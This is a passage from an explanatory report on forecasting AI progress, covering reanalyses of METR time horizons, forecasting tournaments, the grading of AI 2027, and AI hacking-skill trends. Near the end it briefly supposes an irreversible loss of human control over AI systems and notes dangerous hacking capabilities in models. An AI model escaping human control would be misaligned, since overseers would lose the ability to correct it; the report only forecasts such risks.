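METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Under that assumption, going from a three-minute task to a 30-minute one adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both multiply the time by ten. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption and fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Their only firm requirements were that longer tasks are never easier on average and that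 one curve applies to all 26 models.

Task difficulty for AI models rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. The horizons of GPT-4-generation models were in the flat stretch, so a large jump in them could reflect a small gain in ability.

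To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to about four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. Their two statistical models did better than the simpler version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave nearly the same results, so the reanalysis barely changes the most recent points on the plot.

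The reanalysis also found that repeated attempts contain less information than METR's calculation implies. If attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In fact, this happened 83% of the time. A model that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so running it eight times on one task provides less information than testing it on eight different tasks.

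#### Ability in units of time

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's straight-line assumption was wrong about the flat stretch but roughly right across the whole set of tasks, so its method still recovered ability well. METR's plot is therefore more reliable as a record of growing ability than as a measure of specific horizons in minutes.

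In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that the Epoch index, which rises in a gentle straight line, and time horizons, which shoot upwards, are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. In the conversion formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, each unit on the index multiplies the horizon by the same amount, so steady growth in the index means exponential growth in the horizon. Whether AI progress is exponential is then partly a question of units. A real plateau would show up on either scale, however, so his argument does not help predict whether one is coming.

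Human time is also a much worse guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little relation to AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Its author, who also helped write the original paper, thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. A month-long horizon in software would not imply a month-long horizon in laboratory biology, where some of the most feared dangers lie.

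#### METR's correction and other defensible choices

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its method. Its fitting program included a penalty on steep curves (regularisation), which statisticians often use to avoid fitting noise. The penalty made every model's success curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so METR overestimated their horizons. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

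Alexander Barry, who wrote up the correction for METR, then tested other reasonable analytical choices. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the plot and the one most affected by the shortage of long tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed all of these failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

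The reason is that the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against it. The fitted curve becomes shallower to compensate, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Barry tried about ten other curves, and for Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every AI model the same steepness, and Nguyen and Fithian also used that version as their starting point.

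A few tasks can also greatly change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research problems in a set called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is especially good at this type of problem.

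Barry was least sure about how to treat errors in the task lengths. He estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the tasks that look longest probably look that way because somebody overestimated them, which makes a model that completes them look stronger than it is. To estimate the effect, he added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. As he points out, this is itself an extrapolation beyond the data, and he could not rule out a correction anywhere between nothing and 60%.

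| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The gap between the highest and lowest figures is about 1.2 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, starting a projection from the lowest figure instead of the highest delays every milestone by about five months. Fitting the trend to a different period changes the dates much more. But the noise adjustment makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so it mainly lowers the recent end of the trend line. If the adjustment is correct, recent progress has been slower than METR's shortest doubling times suggest.

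#### The shortage of long tasks

Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions. METR's intervals already include this uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction. Critics had earlier made a related complaint that few of the old tasks were of the most relevant length. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 would take a person between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

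The larger set of tasks helped only briefly. No task in it takes a person more than 30 hours, and the set was already "nearly saturated" a month after its release, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model succeeds at almost every task, very little data constrains the long end of its curve.

The month-long milestone, 167 hours, is more than five times as long as any task in the set. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line with the logarithm of human time beyond that point. If there is another flat stretch, a small improvement could take models from tasks that take days to tasks that take weeks. If the line gets steeper, models could be stuck for much longer than the trend implies. Nguyen and Fithian also think extending the benchmark to longer tasks would be difficult, so nobody may be able to check which is true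 before models get there.

### The continuation of what drives progress

A trend line can't account for future changes in the causes of progress. Ho and colleagues showed this by back-testing their index. They fitted a line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line slightly underestimated actual progress.

They think the main reason was the arrival of reasoning models, since every model that advanced the frontier after that point was one. They had chosen the date because it was close to the worst case for the method, right before a major new technique. The error was small even then, which is encouraging, though this is only one test. Ge and colleagues treat the same technique as a temporary boost. Someone who extends the line is in effect assuming that new techniques of similar importance will keep appearing.

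Progress may also have sped up before reasoning models arrived. In the full data, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months after this speedup. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch attributes that acceleration to reasoning models.

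#### If growth in compute slows

Ho and colleagues name a slowdown in the growth of compute as one of the things most likely to break the trend. Their paper also makes it possible to estimate how much this would matter. They assume that a model's capability depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its algorithms, b:

C = k · log F + b

Ho and colleagues estimated k, the effect of compute, from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so their differences in capability should reflect compute. The average k was about 0.17. The researchers could then subtract the effect of compute from each frontier model's score and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

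They concluded that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the total trend of 0.55. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizons, the doubling time would lengthen from about four months to seven and a half. Five doublings, roughly what a model like Claude Opus 4.5 needs to reach month-long tasks, would take about three years instead of less than two.

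This estimate is very uncertain. The three generations give different values of k, so the rate of progress with fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which means a doubling time of between 4.5 and 22 months. The calculation also treats algorithms and compute as separate, but researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A real shortage would therefore probably slow progress more than in the central estimate. But a complete halt in compute growth is an extreme case. Alexander reports that forecasters who model data centre construction expect that the current growth can continue for another few years.

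#### If AI speeds up its own development

If AI speeds up AI research, the curve would bend upwards. The strongest evidence so far is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Public releases are harder to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos, which had dramatic hacking abilities, came two months later. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this could be the start of an acceleration, but it was too early to tell.

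Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a forecaster could detect an acceleration by applying their method to artificial data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

With false alarms this common, a detected acceleration is weak evidence that progress has sped up. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of a speedup should raise that estimate only to about 53% after a positive result, even if the method always detects a real acceleration (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.38)). Ho and colleagues recommend using such results, together with other evidence, to decide what to investigate further.

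#### Reasoning from difficulty instead of trends

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is the wrong method for many of the most important questions. He thinks it works well for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level but fails for tasks that AI can't do at all, because there is no trend to extend. His example is a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about what AI could and couldn't do. Its table did not mention answering questions, programming or mathematics, which were among the most prominent abilities of AI models by 2025.

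Economists have made the same mistake, in his view, by assuming that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In a well-known 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. After machine learning disproved this, other economists described AI as a technology for making predictions, just before it became good at generating text and images.

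Erdil prefers to start from how hard a task is, using the human brain as proof that a certain amount of resources is enough. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years. AI developers can already match both figures, and on most tasks they have as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced the brain's algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit he derives from thermodynamics.

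He then assumes that the compute needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude between what developers have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵. If their cumulative use grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for his model being wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers this an underestimate because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

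The main weakness of this calculation is its assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. No data supports it, and a forecaster who put more weight on the low end would get a much higher probability. Alexander's view suggests one reply to Erdil, which is that understanding the process is the best way to forecast, but when that understanding is this limited, the length of the past trend is a more sensible default. Erdil's objection also applies only weakly to METR's measurements, since AI models can already do many of the software tasks. It applies much more strongly to abilities that current models have hardly begun to show, and a forecaster who uses a software trend to predict when those will appear is making the mistake he describes.

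## Forecasts of AI progress scored against what happened

Reanalysing METR's data shows how well a curve fits past progress, but most published forecast dates also depend on judgement. Researchers can test judgement by recording forecasts before anyone knows the answer and scoring them afterwards. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament that did this systematically. According to Sarma and colleagues, the tournament showed that some people and methods do substantially better than simple baselines. Researchers call people with strong forecasting records superforecasters.

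For a yes-or-no question, a common measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives 2% to an event that then happens scores about 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the answers.

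Four of the resolved questions concerned AI performance. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

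| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four questions were independent, the actual results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the rapid improvement of language models drove all four results, so the errors were closer to one repeated mistake than to four separate ones. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, saw the same error in a forecasting exercise he ran from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the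 true scores fell in the far tail of their forecast distributions.

The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts forecast faster progress than the other group on both climate questions and all four AI questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

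#### Why a simple rule did as well as people

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, enough for weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

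This result is weaker support for extrapolation than it seems, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as disasters, or about quantities that change slowly. A mechanical rule gets both kinds right almost automatically, while a person who thinks hard about each question will sometimes persuade themselves that a change is coming. The comparison also pools all the questions, so it doesn't show how well the trend rule would have done on AI alone.

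The rule's success is even less relevant to forecasts of danger. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the current trend is zero, so both rules predict that it never will. They would score perfectly every year until it happened, without giving any warning. Forecasting when AI will become dangerous also requires judging what a capability will cause, and the tournament did not score such judgements.

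#### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about long-run risk deserve more trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

So the tournament doesn't show whether the best forecasters are worried about AI. It also doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because scores based on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which weakens the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.1, which is hard to tell from zero with 169 people. Predicting benchmark scores might also take a different skill from judging whether people can control a very capable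 system.

### The AI 2025 survey

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. AI Digest (2025), which explains AI trends, later invited people who followed AI much more closely to make forecasts for 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. AI Digest advertised it on social media, in its newsletter and through its own contacts.

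The sample was therefore far from representative. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction.

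About half the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research. The survey's main forecast for each question was the median of the respondents' median estimates.

| Question | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
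| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those from 2022, although they were made only one year ahead. Respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, overestimated SWE-bench Verified, and underestimated Cybench by 20 points. Epoch attributes the Cybench error partly to respondents who didn't extend the existing trend, and partly to those who thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

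The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was below the score o3 had already reached, and the median afterwards turned out too high. Combining the two groups gave almost exactly the right answer. Anyone who forecasts from a short record can miss a jump like this, and may then overreact to it.

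Respondents underestimated revenue growth by nearly half, even though they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August. By the end of 2024, the three companies were really earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would grow two- or threefold. Threefold growth from the correct baseline gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The baseline for the Cybench question was also too low. According to AI Digest, the organisers gave respondents a score of 35% because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already recorded 45%.

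Respondents could also give 80% intervals, meaning ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained it, which is close to the expected 80%. For revenue, only 58% did, so the respondents were overconfident as well as wrong on average.

#### Danger levels as forecasting questions

Four questions were directly about danger, which is rare among scored forecasts. They used the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in 2023, under which it rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a higher level than before by the end of 2025.

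| Area of risk | Change | Median probability | Epoch's resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | none, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts for the three resolved questions have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but on these questions, the people who were nearly right about mathematics and machine-learning benchmarks showed no advantage over that 50% baseline when predicting danger levels.

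The poor average comes entirely from the question about weapons. A model met OpenAI's definition of high risk if it could either enable an expert to develop a novel threat or give meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training. Many respondents argued that developing novel threats would be hard, and as far as Epoch AI knows, they were right. But they overlooked how easily a model might meet the second condition, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done. The mistake resembles a wider tendency to underestimate how much AI would help beginners with biology.

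OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and AI Digest then expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous because the new version tracked the risk differently. Without that question, the average Brier score is 0.14, and the respondents look fairly good. A forecast about a company's danger threshold depends on how the company defines the level and tests its models, as well as on what the models can do.

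#### What good short-run scores say about longer timelines

The accuracy of the survey's benchmark forecasts for 2025 is weak evidence that human-level machines will arrive by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) describes the world as "naively" on track for 2030, because those forecasts were about right and the median respondent expected such machines by then. But respondents who expected them by 2030 and those who expected them later predicted 2025 about equally well, so we can't tell from their scores which group is right about 2030. The later group scored slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

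Epoch AI notes that forecasters can agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about how well those scores predict useful work. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, and Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree about the second question, so scoring only their benchmark forecasts would not test their main disagreement.

Members of the AI Futures Project did well in the survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own entry anonymous. Because he had these roles while his colleagues were competing, there is reason to give their rankings a little less weight, although most of the outcomes were public numbers.

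### Cotra's scorecards

Ajeya Cotra came third in the same survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where scores jumped about a week after she submitted her answers. She also predicted that the three companies' annualised revenue would reach about $17 billion, a little over half the true figure. People usually expect forecasters to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating usefulness.

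In January 2026 she published new forecasts for the end of that year. Her median for METR's longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and about 40 hours. She expected a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from 154, and combined annualised revenue of $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion.

Cotra found her time-horizon forecast too conservative within about a month. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least on some attempts, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that take people more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. But METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so METR may not be able to score either her original median or the new guess.

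She also made ten predictions about specific tasks, in five pairs. In each pair she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about a 20% chance, so she expected to see roughly four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them in mid-August:

- In games, Claude models had finished two Pokémon titles, which met the easier target. No agent had come close to a top player's win rate in Slay the Spire 2, a complex card game.
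- In logistics, it was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party on its own, and planning a wedding for 100 guests was clearly still out of reach.
- In video, a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt seemed close. A ten-minute film of festival quality had not appeared, though she wouldn't have been very surprised to see one by December.
- In game design, AI could probably produce a visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale, but not a really good text game.
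- In mathematics, several systems had a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad, including its hardest problem. AI had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, although it may not have been able to write the papers up well enough for a top journal.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones in her forecast 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She graded herself with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, and several verdicts depended on her interpretation. She noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. AI had made some of its least progress on the logistics questions, which involve dealing with many people and keeping a long project in order.

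### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario is harder to score than a list of probabilities. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding in early 2027 and superintelligence following within about a year. The project included specific numbers so that people could check them, and early in 2026 it did so itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

They estimated a pace of progress for each quantity. If the world takes ten months to get as far as the scenario got in six, the pace is 0.6. They averaged the paces within each category and then combined the categories, which gave an overall pace between 58% and 66% of the scenario's, or about 65%. Averaging the paces of the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which had grown roughly as they expected.

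The scenario's intelligence explosion spans 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had since improved faster than expected, and by August Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

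#### Which measures ran ahead and which fell behind

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion for its leading company. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted.

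The forecasters also thought they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. Because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the scenario's figure for the start of the year. This error matters more than the others because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI and the economy, objected that the speedup was only 17% of the predicted amount, and that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in practice.

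*AI 2027*'s forecast of time horizons can be scored as a success or a clear miss, depending on which trajectory is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error. Against a corrected trajectory that reaches a superhuman coder equally early, the pace was 104%. The authors reported both figures and said that their newer model would give something in between.

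#### Authors marking their own work

The forecasters chose the quantities, estimated the unpublished ones, and decided how to average them. They were open about these choices, and their headline figure was less flattering than the alternatives they calculated. Their qualitative grades are more generous. They judged most of these predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. Such predictions are hard to get wrong, and a few had come true before publication. The forecasters conceded that they had misjudged the size of the lead. In the scenario, competitors trail the leading company by three to nine months, but they put the real gap between the top US companies at zero to two months.

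Outside readers reached broadly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) estimated in autumn 2025 that reality was about one month behind the scenario. After six months, that implies a pace of about 83%. A pace of 65% would have meant a delay of about two months, so the two estimates differ by only about a month. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) listed 53 predictions in April 2026 and counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. Another 13 were only beginning to appear, and the remaining nine were not yet testable.

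The tracker also suggests that some risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. In *AI 2027*, an AI model gains exceptional hacking ability in early 2027. About a year before that, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. If the pattern holds, a single pace for the whole scenario is misleading, since progress averaging 65% of the predicted speed could still bring a particular danger earlier than predicted.

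#### What the scenario claimed

Whether 65% counts as a failure depends on what the authors were predicting, and they should have expected progress somewhat slower than their scenario. Scott Alexander, one of them, called it an 80th-percentile fast case in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, though he considered 2027 the single most likely year. Some of his colleagues had medians in the early 2030s.

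The name encouraged a different reading. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Lifland said that people had focused on the year more than his group expected, and that some were annoyed that it wasn't the group's median. He also accepted that critics had found real problems in the timelines forecast. His median for a superhuman coder had moved about two years later, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, before both moved earlier again in 2026. These revisions are reasonable responses to evidence, but they make the forecast hard to score, because a grader has to decide which version to use.

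### Older forecasts

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted one year, assumed the prediction was right, and then predicted the next, as he later did in *AI 2027*. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted growing hype and revenue, training runs costing more than $100 million, and US restrictions on chip exports to China, though it dated the restrictions to 2024 and they came in 2022. It also predicted that developers would move from simply making models bigger to having them work longer before answering, and that AI assistants would become important around 2026. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by then, and he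 now thinks the number is in the billions.

His wrong predictions were mostly about how people and institutions would react. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political worlds, which mostly didn't happen. He also overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, and expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. Predicting the next technical step was easier than predicting what governments, companies and voters would do with it, and a forecast of danger usually needs both predictions.

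Kokotajlo says he was lucky with some of the exact years. There is also a selection effect, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers now remember his essay because it did well. Its success is good evidence that detailed technical forecasting is possible, but anyone who picks the best of many forecasts after the event should expect its author's next one to be less accurate.

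Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report was the most influential forecast of its time and made a large error in the other direction. It used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level system. It then projected when developers could afford that much, based on how much they would spend and how quickly hardware prices would fall and algorithms would improve. The report correctly predicted that developers would keep scaling up their models, but its timeline centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says "no longer seems plausible".

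Most of the error came from algorithms. The projections of spending and hardware prices were roughly right, but the report assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was closer to 200%, or a tripling each year. A thousandfold improvement takes about 26 years at the assumed rate and a little over six at 200%. Cotra had based her figure mainly on one study of an old image-recognition task, for which researchers had already made most of the easy improvements. She had said that this was the estimate she was least sure of.

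A complicated model can depend almost entirely on one poorly known number, however precise its other inputs seem. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* responds to the post-mortem by describing a separate report in which different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. That report stated the spread in its introduction and focused on possible pathways and how to respond to each. The AI Futures model has the same weakness because it relies on an estimate of current uplift, the quantity on which *AI 2027* was least accurate.

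### Forecasts that have not resolved

Forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so there is no simple correction to apply to the next one. Someone who learned from the 2022 tournament that forecasters underestimate progress, and then predicted faster progress on everything, would have been wrong about SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and right about revenue. Cotra overestimated progress on most benchmarks in one year and underestimated time horizons in the next.

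In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research says the prediction will be clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. Redwood gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

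Redwood and Anthropic both relied on intermediate steps that can already be checked. Redwood doubted Anthropic's forecast partly because of METR's trend, which then implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured at least that for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, so progress beat the trend by more than half a year. But Redwood had also worked out what Anthropic's forecast required, including a fivefold speedup of research engineers by September 2026. In August Kokotajlo estimated the speedup at twofold, and Anthropic's staff had put it at fourfold. On these estimates, AI had progressed more slowly than Anthropic's forecast required.

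The 2022 tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. The most important forecasts may never get a useful score. For 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research and a 0.5% chance to an irreversible loss of control over AI systems.

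Suppose another forecaster had put the chance of losing control at 5%, and the year passes safely. A safe year was 99.5% likely on Cotra's forecast and 95% likely on the other, so somebody who had trusted the two equally should now trust them 51 to 49. If both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take about fifty safe years to favour Cotra's by ten to one. A single loss of control would immediately favour the higher estimate by ten to one, but too late to help anybody decide what to do.

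## Whether rising capability has brought the predicted dangers

Researchers may never be able to score forecasts of catastrophe usefully, but they can already check smaller things that a prediction of dangerous AI implies. First, an AI system has to show a hazardous skill in tests. Then it has to give real help to somebody who would misuse it, or use the skill itself without permission. Finally, somebody has to suffer harm that would not have happened otherwise. Sarma and colleagues similarly separate capability, deployment and change in society, because people who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive are often giving dates for different stages.

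Researchers have plenty of evidence about how well AI systems perform on tests, but much less about how much they help real people. The evidence of harm consists mostly of individual cases.

### Hacking skill in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, estimates time horizons for hacking tasks. Its method resembles METR's, but AISI focuses on an 80% success rate. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task to make results comparable across years.

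In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend implied. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* said it was not yet clear whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

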